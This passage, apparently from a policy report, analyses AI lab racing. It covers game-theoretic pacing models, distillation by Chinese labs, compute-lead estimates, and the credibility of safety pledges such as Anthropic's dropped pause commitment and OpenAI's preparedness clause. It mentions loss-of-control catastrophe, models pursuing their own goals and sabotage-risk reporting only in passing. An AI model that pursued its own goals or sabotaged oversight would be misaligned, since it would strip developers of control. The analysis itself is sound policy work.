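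Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common share would not hold, since each lab would gain by speeding up. But labs in his model choose only once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks the pledge. The model therefore doesn't rule out a pledge backed by a threat to resume racing, and such a threat sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The threat would have to outweigh a large temptation to cheat, and it would work only if rivals detected the cheating before the cheater had effectively won.

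### Full openness and the White House accord

Gan's labs would slow to the common pace, without any limit on research, if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All of them would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would end. The externality would also disappear, because each lab's research would move every lab forward, spreading the benefit of speed across the industry in the same way as the danger.

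In Armstrong's model, a tie was the most dangerous position because either lab could pull ahead by cutting safety. Under full openness, no lab could pull ahead, but this would be hard to achieve because a lab that published a few months late or kept some research private would regain an advantage. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. So might criminals, whom Gan leaves out because he defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI. A lab can reveal how capable its models are without revealing how it built them, which would shorten the deployment gap while giving foreign rivals and criminals less to use.

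Six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits, in September 2026. It sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model the race stays as fast as before. Audits might still push labs to devote more of their computing power to safety. If every lab raised that share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would respond by putting 75% into capability research. That reduction is slightly larger than the one a single lab achieves by almost stopping, so an accord that failed to slow the race could still be worth having. However, this accord does not require labs to increase safety's share that much.

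Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25% more productive and the labs didn't speed up, the risk would fall to 63%. In Gan's model, the labs speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the cases he tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. The model doesn't cover how well the audits would work. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it may do little to help rivals see one another's progress.

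### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's main inputs are judgments about a scenario rather than estimates from data. He takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and a 40% risk under strict regulation from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although they don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff. If the racing risk were below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs race faster than Gan assumes, so the contest wouldn't be needed to explain their speed.

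Gan's finding that labs race faster than they would under a common rule is more reliable than his numbers. It holds in every case he reports, including takeoffs lasting from 9 to 36 months. But his labs discount the future at only 3% a year, so they lose little by delaying for years. If investors wanted 15%, a month of delay would have to remove five times as much hazard to be worthwhile, and the best common rule would be less strict. He also leaves out revenue during the takeoff. A lab that did less research could sell the spare computing power, which would make slowing down less costly, unless its customers left for a better model.

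Risk also depends on the number of competitors. In Gan's model, it is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. Fudenberg and Koh model only two companies, which makes mutual restraint look easier than it would be in an industry with five or six. The companies in their model also can't speed up safety progress, because the threshold rises at the same rate however much they spend.

Competitors abroad could also undo a domestic rule. In a companion paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a foreign follower takes about 14 months to overtake labs that keep to the 0.06% limit.

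### When labs disagree about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know the hazard and agree on it, which real labs don't. They don't study what happens without that assumption, but their model suggests an answer. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 15%, suppose one lab thinks the hazard is 10% a year while its rival thinks it is 2%. The sceptical lab prefers a race to joint pacing, so it races whatever the worried lab does. The worried lab would have paced with a willing partner, but at 10% its best response to a rival that always races is to race too. Both labs therefore race, even if the worried lab is right about the hazard.

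Suppose instead that the worried lab thinks the hazard is 20%, and that it is at the safety threshold with a six-month lead. It would now slow down on its own, but only until the sceptic caught up. If it went at half speed, that would take a year, giving safety research that time to advance. After that, the sceptic's progress would determine the level of danger, and the worried lab would lose profits by holding back without making anyone safer.

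A worried lab may keep racing even if it only suspects that its rival is a sceptic. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study companies that each suspect the other may never stop. When the danger is high enough that each would stop immediately if its rival did, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other to be willing to stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. When trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop rarely race forever. Trust is harder to maintain with several rivals. If each of four competitors has an independent 10% chance of being unwilling to stop, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them is.

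In the *Racing to Ruin* model, better monitoring doesn't always help. A company that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to go first. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop, and only much faster detection makes one possible again. The model also treats stopping as permanent, which makes going first unusually risky. A lab that pauses training can start again if nobody follows, so the results probably understate the prospects for temporary pauses.

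Labs may also agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that such disagreement is likely even among people who try to act responsibly. A lab that was more optimistic about its safety research could think it was pacing while its rival saw this as cheating. If both had threatened to race after any breach, this honest disagreement would start a race that neither wanted.

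Disagreement about risk may matter less when a rule binds everyone. In Gan's model, labs that expected a 75% risk from racing would want every lab to put 0.06% of its computing power into research, and labs that expected a 25% risk would want 0.72%, so both groups would favour something close to a halt. By the same formulas, labs that expected only a 5% risk would want about a quarter, which is half the share that Gan assumes for a race. That last result is fragile, since the share rises to more than three-quarters if the labs discount the future at 4% a year instead of 3%. It also assumes that the labs would gain little from faster progress if they all sped up together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where progress raises everyone's profits, a sceptical lab would refuse to slow down voluntarily and would also oppose the rule.

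## If the leading labs slow down, do the followers overtake them?

If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only labs to slow down, other American labs could probably overtake them within months. Chinese labs would find it much harder because they have far fewer chips. They also owe part of their progress to copying American models, so a slowdown by the leaders would leave them less to copy.

### Google, Meta and xAI

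In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between them, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware. Google and Meta also have plenty of chips. Each of America's tech giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, according to *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* in Hindustan Times.

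Elon Musk's xAI has also been close to the leading labs. Its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the difference is about two months of progress.

These companies learn from the leaders by hiring their researchers and reading what they publish, but they could make progress without the leaders' help. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits OpenAI and Google with several of the main inventions behind today's models, including reasoning models. A leader that fell back by three months would therefore probably lose its place to one of these rivals, and its restraint would achieve much less than a limit on everyone, as in Gan's model. A law that bound every American lab would solve this problem among American labs, but it would not bind labs in China.

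### How Chinese labs keep up

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI describes three ways a lab with little computing power can stay competitive: finding better methods faster than its richer rivals, copying their methods, or training on their models' output. Only the first could put it ahead.

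In December 2026, the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American labs slowed down. It calls the various ways of following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

The best-known way is distillation, in which a developer prompts someone else's model and uses the answers as training data, as Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, explained to the US Senate. This saves the follower much of the trial and error that the leader had to go through. American firms now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. Matching a frontier model would take far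 more data.

Chinese labs seem to be collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in early 2026 that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. These counts depend on Anthropic's judgment of which customers were distilling. Moonshot, one of the firms it named, says its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes.

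Followers also save money by waiting. They can skip approaches that failed for the leader and buy training data and practice environments that vendors sell more cheaply a few months later. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Spies can also steal research secrets or a model's weights. Most of these ways of catching up help followers less if the leader has made less progress.

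Chinese labs also depend on American chips, and would still depend on them if the leading labs slowed down. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that these chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some legally, smuggle others and rent many more in foreign data centres.

Events in late 2026 suggest that losing access to American models hurts the followers. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are harvesting 90% to 99% less data because of new safeguards. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, then missed its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the project told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times. But this explanation comes from one anonymous source, and AI models run late for many reasons.

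The safeguards may not last. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Labs can hide a model's reasoning, but customers who use the model for programming still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese labs can run the code to check it, then train on what works.

### What computing power is worth in months

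ChinaTalk takes its main numbers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, and combines them with the lag that Epoch AI measured. The institute estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. If capability rises with computing power as it has in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover 6.5 of those months, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

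That leaves 6.5 months, close to the seven-month lag that Epoch AI observes. But the match is only partly reassuring, because theft, cheaper data and copied methods should narrow the gap further. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting as a whole shortens the lag by more than 6.5 months. It also adds about two months to the observed lag, because Epoch AI dates models by their public release and American labs often keep their best ones internal for months. By these estimates, Chinese labs would be more than 15 months behind without drafting, which is more than the difference in computing power explains.

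If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, every doubling is worth the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13/4 = 3.25 months:

lead from computing power = 3.25 × log₂(American ÷ Chinese computing power)

Halving the American labs' computing power would therefore set them back 3.25 months. By the same formula, the 6.5 months that Chinese companies recover through distillation equal two doublings of computing power, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving those companies four times as many chips.

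The remaining lead depends on whether drafting gets harder as the gap closes. The table shows that lead in months for two cases, one where drafting always recovers 6.5 months and one where it always recovers half the lead from computing power.

| American computing power | Ratio to Chinese | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
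| Unchanged | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 8 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Quarter | 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Eighth | 2 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.6 |

The lead never falls below zero because a follower can't overtake the leader by copying it. The last column seems more realistic, since a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. Either way, American labs could halve their computing power and stay ahead, but cutting it to a quarter might eliminate their lead.

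These numbers are for a single cut, after which American computing power grows as fast as before. If it stopped growing instead, the American labs would lose another 3.25 months of their lead every time the Chinese labs doubled their computing power. Labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a cut would probably also slow the discovery of better methods.

The starting ratio is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, the AI Futures Project estimated that America had five times China's computing power and that China was three to six months behind. Under the formula, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of 7.5 months without drafting, or 3.8 months if drafting recovers half. With that drafting, halving American computing power would leave a lead of only two months.

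Individual models don't follow the formula closely. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5. That should have put xAI about nine months ahead under the formula, yet Grok 4 scored lower. The formula is meant for a lab's total computing power rather than a single training run, but xAI's experience shows that a lab can use more compute and still produce a weaker model.

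### Limiting training or delaying release

ChinaTalk compares two ways for American labs to hold back. Input limits restrict what goes into a model, for example by capping computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. Release delays let labs keep building models but make them hold finished ones longer for safety tests. ChinaTalk concludes that input limits would shrink American labs' lead but probably not eliminate it, while release delays would preserve the real lead and might widen it.

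A delay works this way because outsiders can distil only a model they can use, while the lab's own researchers can use it as soon as it is finished. Suppose American labs hold each model for two months before release, and the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best public American one. The Chinese model is then nine months behind the best internal American one. Now suppose the American labs hold their models for six months longer.

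If Chinese labs didn't need American models at all, they would come within a month of the public frontier but remain nine months behind the internal one. If they depended on them completely, they would slow down until they were again seven months behind the public frontier and 15 months behind the internal one. ChinaTalk expects the result to be closer to the second case, since it estimates that drafting is worth about six months.

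*The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes a similar delay for military reasons. The US military would have exclusive use of breakthrough models for a time before the public gets them.

Kimi K3 is some evidence that followers don't depend heavily on the leading labs' models. Moonshot announced it in July 2026, about a month after Anthropic first let the public use a Mythos-class model, so Moonshot had little time to distil that model. Yet K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, though, and it could have learned from older American models that were already public.

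Delaying release does less for safety than limiting inputs because the labs' internal models keep getting stronger, and unreleased models can also do harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in. In the example, the deployment gap also grows from two months to eight, which would make it harder for rivals and governments to see what a lab has built. A thief who stole an internal model's weights would gain the full eight months at once, so longer delays make security more important.

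Input limits reduce those dangers, but they could release chips onto the market. Chinese firms might rent the computing power that American labs no longer used, unless export controls stopped them.

### Reasons the lead might not last

Some estimates of China's lag are shorter than seven months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute that put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The study covered open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that the best such models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points is almost seven months of progress, so the same data can support an estimate of four months or almost seven.

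Estimates of the lag have also changed quickly. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone because of Kimi K3. By November, Tom's Hardware wrote that the lag could grow to nine months because of safeguards against distillation and new limits on renting chips.

Chinese labs may also need American models less than ChinaTalk assumes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that the large gains now come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a model learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers help it get started but aren't necessary. The essay concedes that starting without them uses more computing power, which Chinese labs lack.

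Losing access to American models could even help Chinese labs in the long run by forcing them to be more original. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, he argued that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to move ahead. Epoch AI doubts that labs with few chips will innovate faster than those with many, because new ideas need expensive experiments and the richer labs can pay researchers more.

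A long slowdown would be riskier than a short one because China is trying to replace American chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about later years.

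American labs could lose customers even if they kept their technical lead. Many Chinese models are cheap, and companies can run the open-weight ones on their own computers. ChinaTalk argues that the revenue American labs lost wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But an American lab still loses revenue when a customer downloads a free model instead.

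Automated research could matter more than any of this. It should favour American labs, which have more chips and so can run more AI researchers. A ban on automated research only in America would give up that advantage. Suppose the ban begins when American labs reach the level needed for automation, and Chinese labs reach it 6.5 months later. If automation then doubled the Chinese labs' speed while American labs continued at the old pace, the Chinese labs would catch up in another 6.5 months, or 13 months after the ban began.

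### How large a lead is enough?

Dario Amodei says democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because he thinks Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei (2026) also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But the present lead is seven months, or about nine counting internal models, so his limit would allow a slowdown of less than a year.

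He therefore wants to widen the lead first. He has urged the US government to tighten controls on chip exports and crack down on distillation, and Anthropic says that with such measures democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028. Both measures would also weaken Anthropic's competitors. If ChinaTalk is right, the leaders may not have to wait for a larger lead, because slowing by a year would shrink their current one by less than a year.

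A condition like Amodei's can also become a reason never to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks many of them overrate China's other strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't make up for missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

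American officials have mostly opposed a slowdown. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that labs should be accountable but that America had to stay ahead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, estimated America's lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts". But he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales, which would help Chinese labs catch up.

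Washington has instead tried to slow the followers. In April, the White House accused Chinese firms of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required a licence to rent Chinese companies large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person familiar with its operations.

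DW reports that Beijing calls the distillation charges baseless and describes American threats of sanctions and model bans as "technological bullying". In July, President Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech discussed in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. Neither statement says whether China would slow down if America did.

Commentators in China's state media are suspicious of American calls to slow AI development. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) relays telecoms analyst Ma Jihua's view that American companies all want others to slow down while they keep going. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if America is comfortably ahead. But if America gets that lead by cutting off Chinese labs' supply of chips, it also gives people like Ma more reason to think that a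 slowdown is a way to hold China back.

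## Why is one lab's promise to hold back hard to believe?

A lab's promise to hold back is hard to believe because the lab usually writes the promise itself, judges whether it has kept it, and can change it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a promise binds when others can see a breach and the person who made it can't easily get out of it. He noted that the right to be sued is valuable to a company because nobody would dare to lend it money otherwise. A rival usually can't sue a lab for training a model it said it would hold back.

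### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy named dangerous abilities that a model might reach, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards Anthropic would need in place by then. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would have "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

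Anthropic's pledge to hold back allowed exceptions from the start, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic put this exception in a footnote and didn't correct the many people who took the pledge to be unconditional.

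The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct while the safeguards were not too burdensome. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger filters against chemical and biological weapons and tightened its security. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the filters would have been weaker without the policy, because building them took work from many departments with other priorities. In the same month, though, the company narrowed its security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its log of the policy's versions, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

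The next level of safeguards would have been far more burdensome because it meant protecting models from government-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought they might need this protection within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could achieve it in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. It now separates the steps it will take regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing safeguards, from those it recommends for the whole industry. It moved protection against theft by governments to the recommendations. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models.

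Anthropic's main reason was that a lab may fall behind less careful ones if it stops alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026), which announced the new version, concluded that such unclear evidence made a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.

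Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could mean a pause. One case fits this description. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was getting harder to be sure. If the model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, doubling the pace of AI progress.

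A company that wanted to avoid a burdensome obligation would have done the same. But Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

Karnofsky wanted the policy to push Anthropic's own staff to build safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. Neither aim requires an unbreakable promise, and he never saw a voluntary pause as the policy's main purpose. He also thinks rigid promises can misdirect effort. He worries, for example, that Anthropic concentrated on protecting model weights and neglected more ordinary security. This is a good argument for a flexible policy, but a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do, and it can't learn that from a policy Anthropic can rewrite.

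Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending the launch would have the same effect. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs. Still, they prefer the rewritten policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that officially breaking commitments is better than "silently breaking them later", though he thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments.

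Williams and Freund suggest promises Anthropic could have made instead, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability level. These would place little burden on Anthropic, and outsiders could check them more easily than they can check whether a risk is acceptable.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In April it added a reminder that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Although it had just dropped its pledge, it was holding back at the time, and it kept its Mythos models from the general public until June. But no rival could have counted on that restraint.

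In November, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't see what Anthropic's leaders believe, so they couldn't tell whether the company had broken this promise.

### Promising more than a lab can deliver

A lab may also break a promise because it turns out to be impossible to keep. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a lab that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month. So that a rival can't overtake it, the lab also promises to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

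In Gan's example, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without any safety research. The lab has to halve the danger nearly six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab puts all its computing power into safety, so the work takes about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, counting 18 months of full-speed development and 12 months of permitted delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even a lab that does only safety research would need more than 30 months.

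Gan finds a plan that keeps both promises if safety research is about a fifth more productive than that bare minimum. The lab first works only on safety, then develops new models at the usual speed with a smaller share of its computing power, because the total has grown in the meantime. After a year's wait, it needs an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The version that devotes the most to safety leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Under that version, customers lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

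Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a lab that makes both promises can't know whether it can keep them. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tied its models to safeguards it later saw no way to build in time.

### OpenAI's clause and its charter

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which contains its rules for dangerous capabilities, saying that in this case "we may adjust our requirements".

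OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for an adjustment. The company would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

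The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because rivals would at least know that OpenAI had relaxed its standards. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other conditions. The condition on overall risk also becomes easier to meet as rivals become more reckless. If a dangerous model is already on sale without safeguards, a second one adds less to the total risk, so OpenAI could honestly conclude that relaxing its standards would change little. If every lab had such a clause, one careless competitor could lead all of them to lower their standards.

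Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. An online essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence, it would help that rival instead of competing with it. One example in the charter of what might trigger this is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Experts disagree so widely about such forecasts that OpenAI could nearly always argue that the time had not come, even if it accepted that the rival shared its values. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, and a company with investors would find it hard to hand its work to a competitor.

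### Have labs kept earlier promises?

Labs have a mixed record on promises that are easier to keep than one to hold back capability. Starting in 2023, three years before the White House accord, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the US government on matters such as outside testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. On average they got about half the available points, and OpenAI did best with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. Some companies may have good security that they sensibly keep private, but outsiders can't tell them apart from companies that did nothing.

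Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and in one area didn't design its tests to establish the safety margin it had promised. It judged that these lapses posed little risk. It also extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six.

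None of these promises required a lab to fall behind its rivals. The pause pledge might have, but Anthropic withdrew it before it had to pause, so there is very little evidence on whether a lab would keep a promise that made it fall behind.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab can avoid the danger of holding back alone by making its promise conditional on what rivals do. Altman's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators was close to such a promise, and much of Anthropic's current policy is also conditional.

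The starting point of a conditional promise can determine whether labs keep strict safeguards. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if its rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Two labs with the old policy would both stay strict, because neither would give the other a reason to relax, but two evenly matched labs with the new policy could each wait indefinitely for the other to go first. Anthropic has reduced this problem by promising a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguards at a similar cost, so it might follow if another lab went first.

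Bova and colleagues suggest an assurance contract, which takes effect only when every competitor has signed it, so no lab has to hold back before the others commit. But a lab that has signed can still cheat, so the contract works only if the others would find out in time.

### How quickly rivals must notice cheating

Suppose two labs each earn 6 a month while both hold back. A lab that secretly races earns 8 a month until its rival notices, and then both race and earn 3 a month each. Let δ be the value to a lab of money it receives next month, as a fraction of the same amount now, and let k be the number of months before the rival notices. Holding back is worth 6/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth

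(8(1 − δ^k) + 3δ^k)/(1 − δ).

Holding back is therefore at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

If δ, which measures how much a lab cares about the future, is 0.9, holding back is worth 60. Cheating is worth 58.5 if the rival notices after eight months and 60.6 if it notices after nine, so restraint lasts only if the rival notices within eight months. This limit depends heavily on δ.

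| Value of next month's money (δ) | Longest detection time at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 months |
| 0.95 | 17 months |
| 0.9 | 8 months |
| 0.8 | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 1 month |

A monthly discount factor (δ) of 0.9 would reflect great impatience in an ordinary business, but not in a lab that sees a 10% chance each month that the contest will end and payments will stop.

The roughly two-month deployment gap for Anthropic's Mythos models would be well within the eight-month limit. If labs kept finished models private for eight months, a rival that watched only product launches would have no time to spare. Fudenberg and Koh found the same problem with long gaps.

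Schelling suggested dividing a large promise into a series of small ones, so that neither side has to trust the other with much at once. Two labs could agree to pause for two weeks and renew the pause only if each was satisfied that the other had kept to it.

This works only if a cheating lab has something to lose when its rival finds out. Suppose a secret breach wins the race permanently, so the cheating lab earns 8 a month forever, whatever its rival does. At a δ of 0.9, cheating is then worth 80 and holding back 60. Patience, which helped before, now makes cheating more attractive, because at a δ of 0.99 cheating is worth 800 and holding back 600.

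A lab can gain by cheating even if it isn't certain to win. If the rival notices after two months and δ is 0.9, a breach that doesn't win the race for good is worth 39.5. Cheating is then the better choice if the chance of winning for good is more than about 51%. A lab that expects automated research to turn a small lead into a permanent one might well think its chances are that good.

The time to respond to cheating can also shrink during a pause. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that stop advancing their AI while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country could advance if it secretly started again. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months.

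### Boards, trusts and shareholders

A lab can also give people inside the company the power to hold it to its promises. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Both the trust and the board must approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to proceed with a model partly because it would add little to the danger from other companies' models.

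Anthropic said in 2023 that a trust would eventually choose most of its directors. This makes it harder for the company to drop a promise quietly, because more people have to agree and one of them might object in public. But Anthropic also said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board found that its formal powers were weaker than they looked. It dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. They hadn't cited the safety of a particular model as their reason for dismissing him, but a board that tried to stop a launch would also depend on employees and investors who could gain a great deal from that launch.

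Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 gave it many new owners, who may sell if a pause delays revenue. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to do so, not the people a reckless launch might harm.

A listing also has an advantage, because a listed company can face penalties for misleading investors about its safety work. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses could delay revenue, so investors could hardly claim that a pause surprised them.

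### Giving away the prize

A windfall clause is a pledge by AI companies to donate part of any enormous profits they make from AI. It is meant to reduce the reward for racing, so that losing matters less to them. Bova and colleagues add such a pledge to Armstrong's model. In that model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, which is how bad it is for one company if another wins.

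Suppose the companies pledge a share τ of the prize, and that seeing the money go to good causes is d times as bad for them as a disaster. The pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the earlier example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 ran a 60% risk of disaster. If each company values a donated dollar at 75 cents (d = 0.25) and all of them pledge half the prize, enmity falls to about 0.29 and the risk to 30%. If they pledge two-thirds, the leader can be fully safe and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.83 because it no longer runs a 60% risk of losing everything.

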